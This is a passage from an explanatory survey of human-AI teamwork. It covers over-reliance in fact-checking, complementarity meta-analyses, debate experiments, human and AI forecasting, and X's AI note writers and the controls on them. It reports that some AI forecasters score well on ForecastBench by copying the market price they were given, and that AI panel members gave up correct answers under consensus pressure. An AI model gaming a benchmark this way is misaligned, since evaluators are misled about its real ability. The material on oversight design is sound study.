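| Extra round, evidence | 91.3% |
| Third wave, no help | 90.3% |
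| Third wave, evidence | 90.5% |
| Third wave, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Third wave, the same with confidence | 88.9% |

Routing still beat the AI alone, but evidence no longer made a significant difference. The full output with confidence scores now lowered single raters' accuracy on the routed sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practised raters may find the useful evidence for themselves, and they have more correct answers that a wrong verdict could lead them to change.

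The study didn't assign practice at random, so other changes may have contributed. Weaker raters may have left, for example, and some raters had done fact-checking for other teams. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may partly explain the 91.3%. They call complementarity "a moving target", which is fair because a project that had tested its display only once, in the second wave, would have kept using evidence after it stopped helping.

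### How often pairs beat the better partner

Most experiments have found that people with AI help do worse than whichever of the two does better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

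People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The second result depended heavily on which was better. The combination outperformed people alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

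| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine. People who are nearly guessing about hotel reviews have little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The average is therefore evidence about AI advisers and has little bearing on voting or routing. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average was positive (0.22) but far from statistically significant. The DeepMind result is consistent with this, because routing gave people the sentences they handled better than the AI.

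Two later papers make the average look less discouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect, positive or negative, among studies from 2022 and 2023. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical study had one session, 30 items and no practice, and only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each item.

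Berger, Burton and colleagues looked in particular at studies where the AI explained its answers. Without feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With feedback they tended to do better (g = 0.30), but that estimate comes from 24 results and its uncertainty range includes zero. Feedback could plausibly account for the difference, since people who never learn the right answers can't find out which explanations to believe. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways.

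Generative AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35). Only 171 results, from 54 experiments, included the AI working alone, so the −0.35 is much less certain, and it shrinks to −0.20 without outliers. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human audits of their work were small.

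In the update, experiments that divided the work between people and AI had better results. This supports routing, although other differences between the experiments might explain the results. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This doesn't contradict the DeepMind results, because if an AI is usually right, an explanation that persuades people to follow the AI will raise their average accuracy even while it increases over-reliance.

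Results varied across the seven medical studies in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026). In three, doctors working with AI did better than either doctors or the AI alone. In the other four, the AI did better than unaided doctors, but doctors working with it did not correct enough of its errors to do better than the AI alone.

### People and models as judges of debates

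Checking is hardest when the reviewer doesn't know the subject. One proposal for such cases is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Jain and colleagues tried a simple version by showing raters two AI outputs with opposite verdicts. The raters' accuracy was 64.9%, slightly but not significantly below that of unaided raters. People may have ignored the display because it was twice as long as any other. The researchers also had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

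*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with shorter arguments. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar development in science or technology and said how confident they were. In the main debate experiment, participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to three turns of 100 words, and answered again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people started with a mistaken view of the general topic.

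Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. In a separate group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the answers, which might be the wrong one, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that debate is better than a single adviser. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so if the debates had merely led everyone to guess again, accuracy would have risen to about 50%, which is more than half of the gain. The final accuracies differ by nine points, which could easily be chance with groups of only 92 and 80 people.

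Answers that people gave with high confidence after a debate were more likely to be right. In a pooled sample, 74% of answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right, compared with 61.3% of all answers. Weighting votes by confidence gave the best group result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards. One would expect this if discussion mainly makes people's errors more alike.

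Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant. Both models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so they had less to gain than people did. Neither model is current, and stronger ones might do better.

Carro and colleagues also formed panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and prompted each copy to start with either a true or a false belief. When three copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels without that requirement, copies in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models. These judges also had different personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models.

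### What to show at an oversight node

At an oversight node, where a person's decision determines what happens to a machine's output, the best protection against over-reliance is to record the person's answer before showing them the machine's. The project can then count how often each reviewer changes a correct answer to a wrong one, and can send disagreements to someone else, as the hybrid confirmation tree does. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) applies a similar idea to social science research. Where over-reliance is likely to do the most damage, people make their decisions before they can see the results that depend on them.

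Combining answers also works better when they are independent. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which combinations of people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes.

It is also safer to withhold the person's answer from the machine until the machine has given its own than to tell the machine to ignore it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of AI help with diagnosis, one version of the system received the doctor's assessment with an instruction to analyse the case independently first. Its analysis still appeared to be influenced by the doctor's.

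When reviewers answer before seeing the machine's answer, they must judge every item in full, including those the machine got right. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) notes that a project takes on this work before it knows whether it needs independent judgements. If a warning could identify likely machine errors beforehand, people could work independently on only those items, but they would miss errors that triggered no warning. Answering first also requires a question that the reviewer can answer alone, so it suits approving a long document or a computer program poorly.

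The alternative is to show evidence without a verdict. People still have to reach their own conclusion, but they work more slowly than without help. They also benefit less when the machine is right. On those sentences in the DeepMind study's second wave, people were right 79% of the time with evidence alone and 86% when they also saw the machine's reasoning and verdicts. Because the machine chooses the evidence, reviewers may also overlook a source that its search missed.

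Showing reviewers only evidence doesn't give the project a first answer from them, so it needs another way to measure over-reliance. It can withhold all help on a random sample of items with known answers and compare reviewers' accuracy with and without help. This takes some extra checking and may lower accuracy on the unaided items. The comparison has to continue for as long as the help does, because both the reviewers' skill and the machine will change.

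## Forecasting with people and machines together

Measuring over-reliance requires items with known answers, and in most of the projects so far those answers came from people who made mistakes themselves. Forecasting avoids this problem. People and machines give the probability that something will happen by a certain date, and after that date researchers can score their forecasts against what happened, so a machine that has learned the crowd's habitual mistakes gets no credit for repeating them.

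The drawback is noise. Unlikely events sometimes happen, so a poor forecaster can beat a good one on any single question, and it can take hundreds of questions to tell two good forecasters apart.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared error of a probability forecast, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in June. If the bank cuts, the score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If it doesn't, the score is (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

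Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Answering 100% would worsen the expected score to 0.30, and answering 50% would worsen it to 0.25.

Some competitions add up the squared errors for every possible answer. If the bank cuts, the 70% forecast scores 0.09 for "yes" and 0.09 for the 30% it gave "no", for a total of 0.18. Scores range from 0 to 2 in this version and from 0 to 1 in the simpler one, so scores from different competitions often can't be compared.

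### SAGE and the 2019 trial

The largest controlled test of mixed forecasting took place before language models could forecast. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, set up the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether machine models could improve on crowds of human forecasters. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one entry, a system called SAGE, and its trial from April to November 2019.

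The trial asked 398 questions about matters such as elections, oil prices, flu cases and earthquakes. The forecasters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and earned $20 a week for at least five forecasts. The researchers randomly assigned 547 of them to three versions of SAGE:

- **Data:** news articles and charts of past values.
- **Models:** the same, plus a forecast from ARIMA, a standard statistical method that projects a series of numbers forward from its past pattern.
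- **Interactive:** the same, plus tools for changing the model, the range of data it used or the forecast itself.

Charts and model forecasts were available for only 177 of the questions. IARPA's evaluation team ran a control group of 538 people from the same pool, who used a different platform with no charts or model forecasts.

SAGE then combined the forecasts on each question. It kept the most recent 40% and gave the newer of these more weight. It also gave more weight to people with good records, people who updated often in small steps, and people who wrote longer explanations with more sources and numbers. Averaging tends to leave a crowd's forecast too close to 50%, so SAGE moved the result slightly towards 0% or 100%.

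Last, it added the machine's forecast. In the best version of SAGE, a model had the weight of eight average forecasters on time-series questions and of four on other questions, where the models were cruder. The machine's share of the total weight therefore shrank as more people answered. A time-series model had half the weight when combined with eight average forecasters and a tenth when combined with 72.

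SAGE's best official score was 0.3065, compared with 0.3398 for the control group, on the scale from 0 to 2. That is a reduction of almost 10%, but only about an eighth of the standard deviation between questions. Both figures are the best of 40 official versions.

### Where SAGE's advantage came from

Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the scores without parts of the system. Applying SAGE's method of combining human forecasts to the control group's forecasts produced about 31% of SAGE's advantage. Adding the forecasts of SAGE's users brought this to about 97%. Adding the models at the aggregation stage supplied only the remaining 3%.

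About two-thirds of SAGE's users could see model forecasts before making their own, so the 3% figure doesn't measure the machines' whole contribution. On the questions that the strongest model covered, combined forecasts from people who could see model output had Brier scores 6% better than those from people who couldn't. Adding the model at the aggregation stage improved scores by a further 2–3%. Neither gain was statistically significant on its own.

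We also can't credit the whole 97% to a better system, because the best version of SAGE drew on more people. It used the control group's forecasts as well as its own users', for a total of 1,085 people, compared with 538 in the control group. A bigger crowd usually gives a less noisy average, and the published breakdown doesn't separate that effect from the effect of showing people data and models.

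The scores of individual forecasters are a further reason for caution. Benjamin and colleagues standardised these to adjust for the difficulty of each question, so that 0 is average and lower is better:

| Group | Average | Median | Cut-off for the best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Data | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Models | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Interactive | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

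The typical SAGE user did worse than the typical member of the control group. Only skilled forecasters gained from seeing model output. On questions with charts, those who saw the model's forecast scored −0.618, compared with −0.545 for skilled members of the control group. This fits the earlier finding that people who are good at a task are better at judging when to overrule a machine. People rarely used the interactive tools, which seem to have added little.

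The models helped most clearly when human forecasts were sparse. When the researchers deleted random groups of users to simulate spreading the same people over more questions, accuracy fell, but it fell much less when the combined forecast included the models. In another simulation, the researchers repeatedly dropped the worst performers and capped the number of forecasts on popular questions. This left 38% of the forecasts and improved the score of a simple average from 0.397 to 0.375.

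The models and the crowd did well on different questions. The best model was more accurate than the average person and slightly less accurate than the best combination of human forecasts, and the correlation between their scores across questions was only 0.3. The researchers found no clear features of a question that predicted which would do better. A classifier trained on the results late in the season was only slightly better than chance at identifying the questions on which the model would outperform the crowd. This makes it hard to assign each question to the better forecaster, but combining the forecasts doesn't require knowing in advance which will be more accurate.

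### How good the machines have become

SAGE's models could extend a series of numbers but could not assess a news report. Current AI forecasters search for news, reason about it and often average the answers of several language models. The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people on ordinary forecasting questions.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which bots and professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. It picks the ten bots that do best on other questions, combines their forecasts (by taking the median for yes-or-no questions), and compares the result with the combined forecasts of ten professionals. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. A head-to-head score of 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse:

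| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | – |

After the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus could see no clear trend in the bots' results, but the gap between the bots and the professionals then nearly closed. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that the professionals had scored better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The interval around the gap was also less than half as wide as before, with about the same number of questions, so the difference between the teams' scores varied much less from one question to the next.

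In the newest results, published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question. This gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), as could the change since spring. The decline was larger among individual professionals. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

Bots also do well in open competition. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August 2026, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

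### ForecastBench and its human baseline

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Software generates half its questions, called dataset questions, from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for the difference between superforecasters and the leading system, from Cassi AI, and values around 0.15 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no named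 system had done before.

The main objection to the comparison is that the superforecasters' answers come from a single round in July 2024. An earlier post from the Forecasting Research Institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, notes that the newest models had not answered any of the same questions. To compare the two groups, the benchmark uses a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which the institute acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

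Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although they normally discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but it is right that a median of individual forecasts made on one day understates what a team of superforecasters can do. Another of its posts, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, reports one superforecaster's worry that, with new systems entering every two weeks, one of them would eventually pass the human score by luck.

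Several AI systems have now matched human forecasters on ForecastBench, and bots have nearly matched the professionals on Metaculus, so luck is a less convincing explanation than it was. The Metaculus result is better evidence of parity because the bots and professionals answered the same questions at the same time, which removes the need to adjust for difficulty. However, those questions all resolve within a few months.

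### Copying the crowd

Market questions on ForecastBench come with a price or crowd forecast that is ten days old by the time the answers are due. A system can therefore score well by repeating that number. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what copying is worth. ForecastBench converts a Brier score B, adjusted for difficulty, to an index of 100 × (1 − √B), so always answering 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. In August 2026 the index looked like this for market questions:

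| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The test models did little better than always answering 50% until they were given the price. They then did much better, but would have scored even higher by copying it.

Dominus also tested 527 entries separately and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, while none was reliably more accurate after correction for the number of tests. The essay describes this as a comparison with the price the forecasters saw, but the benchmark's score uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which is a harder standard because the market had ten more days of news. Even against the price the forecasters saw, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no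 better than copying it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest to beating the later price. Each would pass the test if it were the only entry tested, which is some evidence that both add information of their own.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) found less value in general-purpose models and more in people, whose forecasts added far more information beyond the market price than the models' did. The human result comes from the same single round in 2024, so it shouldn't carry much weight.

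A machine whose forecast matches the price may have copied it or may have reached the same number from the same news. The difference matters when a system combines the forecast with the price, because a copied forecast adds no evidence, as with copies of one model. Suppose a crowd gives an event a 70% chance, and a machine that has read the crowd's forecast also answers 70%. A system that starts from even odds and treats the two forecasts as independent will wrongly arrive at 84%. SAGE's step of pushing averages away from 50% carries a similar risk. It makes sense if people hold different pieces of information, but not if they have all read the same price.

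Copying also makes the machine depend on the people it appears to match. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test of forecasts of US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market, and its explanations cited market-based trackers. If the traders in that market started copying the machine, both would have less new information.

### When combining forecasts helps

If machines match the best people, it is natural to ask whether the two together do better than either. A formula that Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, apply to AI forecasters helps to answer this. For a simple average of several forecasts,

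squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average.

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 50%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Each forecast is 0.2 from their combined forecast of 70%, so the formula gives 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09, which matches (1 − 0.7)². Whenever the members disagree, the combined forecast scores better than they do on average. But 0.09 is much worse than the 0.01 that the better forecaster scored alone.

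Averaging two forecasters' predictions beats the better forecaster over many questions only if the weaker one is accurate enough and makes different enough errors. If their errors are uncorrelated, the averaged forecast has a Brier score of (a + b)/4, where a is the better forecaster's score and b is the weaker one's. This is lower than a only if b is less than 3a. Real forecasters share some errors because none of them can foresee pure chance, so b must be even lower in practice.

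Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic tested how to divide five forecasts per question among four leading language models and one they had trained for forecasting, using 113 Metaculus questions. The best of the 101 possible teams used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but replacing it lowered the team's score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Replacing either Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5 lowered the score by less than 0.1 points because the two gave similar forecasts. The researchers chose the best team on the same questions they scored it on and gave no error margins, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

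Variety among models also seems to matter when they read each other's reasoning. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), groups of three models forecast 202 questions, read one another's answers and then forecast again. Groups of three different models improved by about 4% on a measure called log loss when all three had the same background information, but groups of three copies of one model did not improve. The gain had a p-value of 0.017, but the researchers didn't correct for making four comparisons.

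Adding weak forecasters for the sake of variety can easily make a team's forecasts worse. In the spring Metaculus tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, but larger teams did worse. In summer, the ten best bots scored −0.26 and all 274 together scored −12.08.

### What people still add

The same arithmetic explains why adding a person sometimes makes a machine's forecasts worse. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models and people to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money, while fundraising was still under way and nobody knew the results. Each model made 870 comparisons, covering every pair of projects in both orders. The people were 346 managers, whose answers the researchers combined, and three investors with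 business degrees.

The ranking by the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the money raised. The best investor's ranking had a correlation of 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking had one of 0.19. Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's lowered Gemini's correlation to 0.67.

Whether this was bound to happen depends on how similar the two rankings were. If two rankings have correlations of a and b with the outcome and r with each other, an equal mixture of them has a correlation of about

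(a + b)/√(2 + 2r)

with the outcome. For Gemini and the investor, that gives:

| Correlation between the two rankings | Gemini and the investor combined |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 |
| 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 0.58 | 0.67 |

The result of 0.67 therefore implies a correlation of about 0.58, at the top of the range that Csaszar and colleagues report between the investors and the best models. At that correlation, even the ideal weighting would have left the accuracy at 0.74, because the investor's ranking contained almost nothing useful that Gemini's lacked. An investor with the same modest accuracy but very different judgments would have helped a good deal.

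The rankings from Gemini and GPT-5 Mini, the strong models that the researchers combined, were even more similar, with a correlation of about 0.77 by the same formula. Combining them still raised accuracy to 0.77, because GPT-5 Mini, at 0.71, was almost as accurate as Gemini. The gain from combining them was not statistically significant, and with only 30 projects, none of these figures is precise.

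The managers also did better on a measure closer to what an investor cares about. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks. The managers ranked the mediocre projects badly but recognised most of the money-makers. Several models did about as well on this measure, so it isn't clear that the managers would have improved on them. But the value of adding people can depend on which mistakes matter most.

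SAGE had better conditions for mixing people and models. Its models and crowd were close in accuracy and did well on different questions. Even so, adding the models at the end improved scores by only 2–3%, perhaps because many forecasters had already taken the models into account.

A pilot study in Berkeley, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), examined how people work with AI on forecasts rather than averaging human and AI forecasts. People in teams of three made individual forecasts on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, either unaided or with one of four language models. Ming then sorted the AI users by how they had worked with the model. "Automators" mostly adopted its answer, "validators" used it to check a guess they had already made, and "cyborgs" went back and forth with it, exploring what might change the outcome.

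| Forecaster | People | Brier score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket price | – | 3.5 |

Overall, the people with AI averaged about 13.6, slightly better than people without it and far worse than the models alone. This is the usual pattern for people with AI advisers. The validators did worse than the score of 25 that someone would get by answering 50% to every question.

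There were only nine cyborgs, and their lead over the models' average was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Ming didn't assign people to styles, so the cyborgs may have been better forecasters to begin with. They scored higher on tests of reasoning, curiosity, intellectual humility and taking other people's perspectives. They may also have had better models, since the four models' scores ranged from 4.6 to 7.1 on their own. Looking up the market price would also have produced a score near 3.5, and according to the notes on how cyborgs worked, they asked what the market might be missing. Ming presents the pilot as a way to generate hypotheses and plans a larger replication.

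People still appear to improve on the crowd's price in some cases. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), superforecasters scored 0.086 on 16 races the day before the election and Polymarket scored 0.101, where lower is better. These scores assume that the Democrat won an undecided race in Alaska. If the Republican won, both scores would be worse, but the superforecasters would still be ahead. This evidence is thin because one national swing can tip many Senate races the same way, and the comparison didn't include an AI forecaster.

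People may add more on questions unlike those in the tournaments. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions but regards conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, as still open. Only one side of the condition happens, so it is hard to show from the outcome whether the person or the machine was right, and forecasting loses the advantage that made it a good test.

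The most useful experiment on ordinary questions would simply average the forecasts of a team of professionals and an equally accurate team of bots. Metaculus has both teams' forecasts on the same questions, and the bots made theirs without seeing the professionals' answers. Averaging them would show directly whether the professionals still add any information that the bots' forecasts lack.

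## AI writers and human judges on Community Notes

Community Notes, X's fact-checking programme, relies on its users to judge whether a correction to a misleading post is fair or useful. No later event settles that question, whereas researchers can score a forecast once its deadline has passed. Any admitted contributor can propose a note on a post, usually a sentence or two with a link to a source, and other contributors rate it. An algorithm then shows the note under the post to everyone, rejects it, or holds it for more ratings.

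AI writers joined Community Notes in September 2025. They can propose notes, but only people can rate them. Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on Community Notes at X, had argued for this arrangement in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They argued that people trust the programme because of who evaluates the notes, regardless of who drafts them.

### The bridging algorithm

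If a simple majority decided, the larger political camp could choose which corrections everyone saw. Community Notes instead uses a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that favours content rated helpful by people who usually disagree. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating with the formula

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain the terms:

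- **μ** is the average rating across all raters and notes.
- **i_u** is how generous rater u is compared with other raters.
- **i_n** is how helpful people find note n, whatever their viewpoint. This is the note's score.
- **f_u** is the rater's viewpoint and **f_n** is the note's slant. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The algorithm chooses the values that best fit all the ratings on the platform. It has no data on who is on the left or the right, but the viewpoints it finds correlate closely with political leaning.

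Suppose μ + i_u is 0.3 for every rater, and viewpoints are either −0.5 or +0.5. Ninety people on one side give a note 1, and ten on the other side give it 0.2 on average. The note's average rating is 0.92, but its score is only 0.3 because the formula treats the difference between the sides as a slant of 0.8. Another note averages 0.8 on each side, so it has no slant and scores 0.5. X would show only the second note, even though the first has a higher average rating.

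According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), Community Notes shows a note if its score is at least 0.40, its slant is between −0.5 and +0.5, and it meets further requirements, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. A note's status can change for two weeks and then locks. X has also added other scoring models, including one from November 2025 that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

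### Why the number of ratings matters

The fitting procedure pulls each note's score towards zero, and the pull is stronger when the note has few ratings. If k people have rated a note, and r is the average amount by which their ratings exceed what the formula would predict without i_n, Laprevotte shows that the score is

i_n = r × k/(k + 8.97).

In effect, every note starts with about nine extra ratings that show no support for it. A well-liked note can overcome them quickly, but a note that people like only moderately needs many more ratings to reach 0.40:

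| Average support, r | Ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 36 |
| 0.45 | 72 |

This protects readers from notes that got a few lucky ratings or a few from the author's friends. But it also means that a mildly favourable rating can disqualify a note. A note with nine ratings and an r of 0.8 scores 0.401, just enough to qualify. If a tenth person's rating is only 0.3 above what the formula expected, the score drops to 0.395 and the note no longer qualifies.

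### How X controls AI writers

AI can write notes much faster than people can rate them, so X limits how many notes each AI writer can submit. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who all work on the programme, describe the controls as of June 2026 in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026).

New AI writers have to pass a test based on their 50 most recent notes. At least 95% of the notes need working links, and at least 98% must get past a classifier that screens for harassment and abuse. Another model, trained on past ratings, checks whether enough of the notes address the post's claim without adding opinions. None of these checks establishes whether a note is true. Of 65 accounts that started the test, 32 published notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active.

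After the test, each writer gets a daily quota that depends on its hit rate. The hit rate is the number of its notes that X showed, minus the number raters rejected, divided by all its notes over a recent period. One version of the calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that covering obscure posts doesn't lower a writer's hit rate.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
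|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% | 500 |

These rewards rise steeply with a writer's hit rate. A writer that used its full quota would have about 5 more notes shown than rejected each day at a hit rate of 10%, and about 100 more at 20%. New writers start with 10 notes a day, and the quota drops to 5 if raters reject three of a writer's last five decided notes. Human writers average a hit rate of only 1.4%, excluding undecided notes with few ratings. An AI writer with that hit rate would get the minimum quota of five notes a day.

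X also controls which posts AI writers can write notes on. People can write notes on any post, but AI writers choose from feeds of posts that users have flagged, for instance by requesting a note or asking Grok, X's AI model, whether a post is true. The smallest feed has about 430 posts a day and is open to every AI writer. The largest has about 24,400 and adds posts much sooner after they are published, but only AI writers with a good record can use it.

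Writers can also delete weak notes. X's own AI writer checks the ratings on its notes every minute and deletes a note if a statistical model predicts that it will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves raters' time, but three or four people's ratings can remove a note that a larger group might have liked. Deleted notes still count against the writer's hit rate.

### X's own AI writer

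In May 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported that eight AI contributors had written 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of the month. It described the people behind them as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. X then revealed that it ran most of the successful AI accounts itself. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, counts six accounts that use X's Community Writer software. In September, these accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all notes shown on X.

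Miller and colleagues give the Community Writer's share of the whole programme for 2–29 June:

| Measure | Community Writer's share |
|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 41% |
| Notes shown | 52% |
| Views of shown notes | 55% |
| Ratings used | 22% |

By these figures, the system gets far more notes shown per rating than other writers do, partly because it avoids posts too obscure to attract enough ratings and partly because it deletes failing notes early. The 22% is therefore good evidence that the system saves raters' time, but weaker evidence that its notes are better written.

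The Community Writer has also extended coverage to more posts. Among posts with a shown note, 42% had no note proposed by a human, and 30% had none proposed by an AI. Miller and colleagues take the 42% to mean that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. That may be true of some posts, but on others, perhaps nobody had planned to write one. The number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers joined.

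Miller and colleagues emphasise that the Community Writer uses the same public interface and follows the same quotas as everyone else. DiResta points out that it still has advantages, since outsiders have to pay for access to Grok and to X posts they could cite as evidence, while X's engineers get both for free. Its scale also helps. In June, the Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes, submitted about 40,000 and had about 3,600 shown. It submitted more than 1,400 a day, nearly three times the limit for a single account. Its success rate of about 9%, counting deleted notes, is similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some of the most prolific people.

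DiResta's larger objection is that X created Community Notes to hand decisions about misinformation to its users, and has now taken much of that power back. Raters can still block any note, and anyone can write a note on a post the AI missed. But X's software now has the most influence over which corrections raters consider.

### Why the success rates conflict

Studies of whether AI or human notes do better seem to contradict one another. Early on, CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found that raters judged both kinds helpful about equally often. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell 2026), a report from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes from September 2025 to March 2026. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months in the same period and found that human notes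 did better. X showed 13.1% of the AI writer's notes and 18.0% of the human notes on the same posts.

The choice of posts can explain much of this. The human notes in Li and Bakker's study were on flagged posts that their AI writer had also chosen. X showed these notes about twice as often as it showed human notes in general, so the choice of posts alone could produce a gap as large as the one Purnell found.

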